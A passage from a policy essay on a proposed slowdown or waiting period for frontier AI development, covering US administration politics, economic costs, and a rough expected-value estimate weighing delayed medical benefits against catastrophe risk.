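President Trump's administration generally opposes strict regulation of AI, which would presumably include a compulsory waiting period. Parekh recounts that when Amodei first called for pacing in September, Washington called it a hoax. Yet *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's unpublished framework for AI models as a de facto licensing system. The White House has also published an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says recommended industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. So the administration accepts some review in practice, but Congress would probably struggle to get a speed limit past the president.

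The economic stakes also make a slowdown hard to pass. Axios reported that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI. IFP warns that a slowdown could reduce growth and delay cures for diseases. Amodei feels the harm of delayed cures personally, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

These losses would be smaller under a limit on research use than under a delay to releases, because customers could keep using existing models and might get new ones on time. The main loss would be getting later generations of AI a few months late. If those generations would prevent a million deaths a year, a delay of 126 days would mean about 345,000 more deaths. The delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by more than about one in 23,000. Someone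 who thinks AI could kill everyone would readily accept that trade, but only if the extra days lower the risk, and a wait during which nobody examines the model might not lower it.
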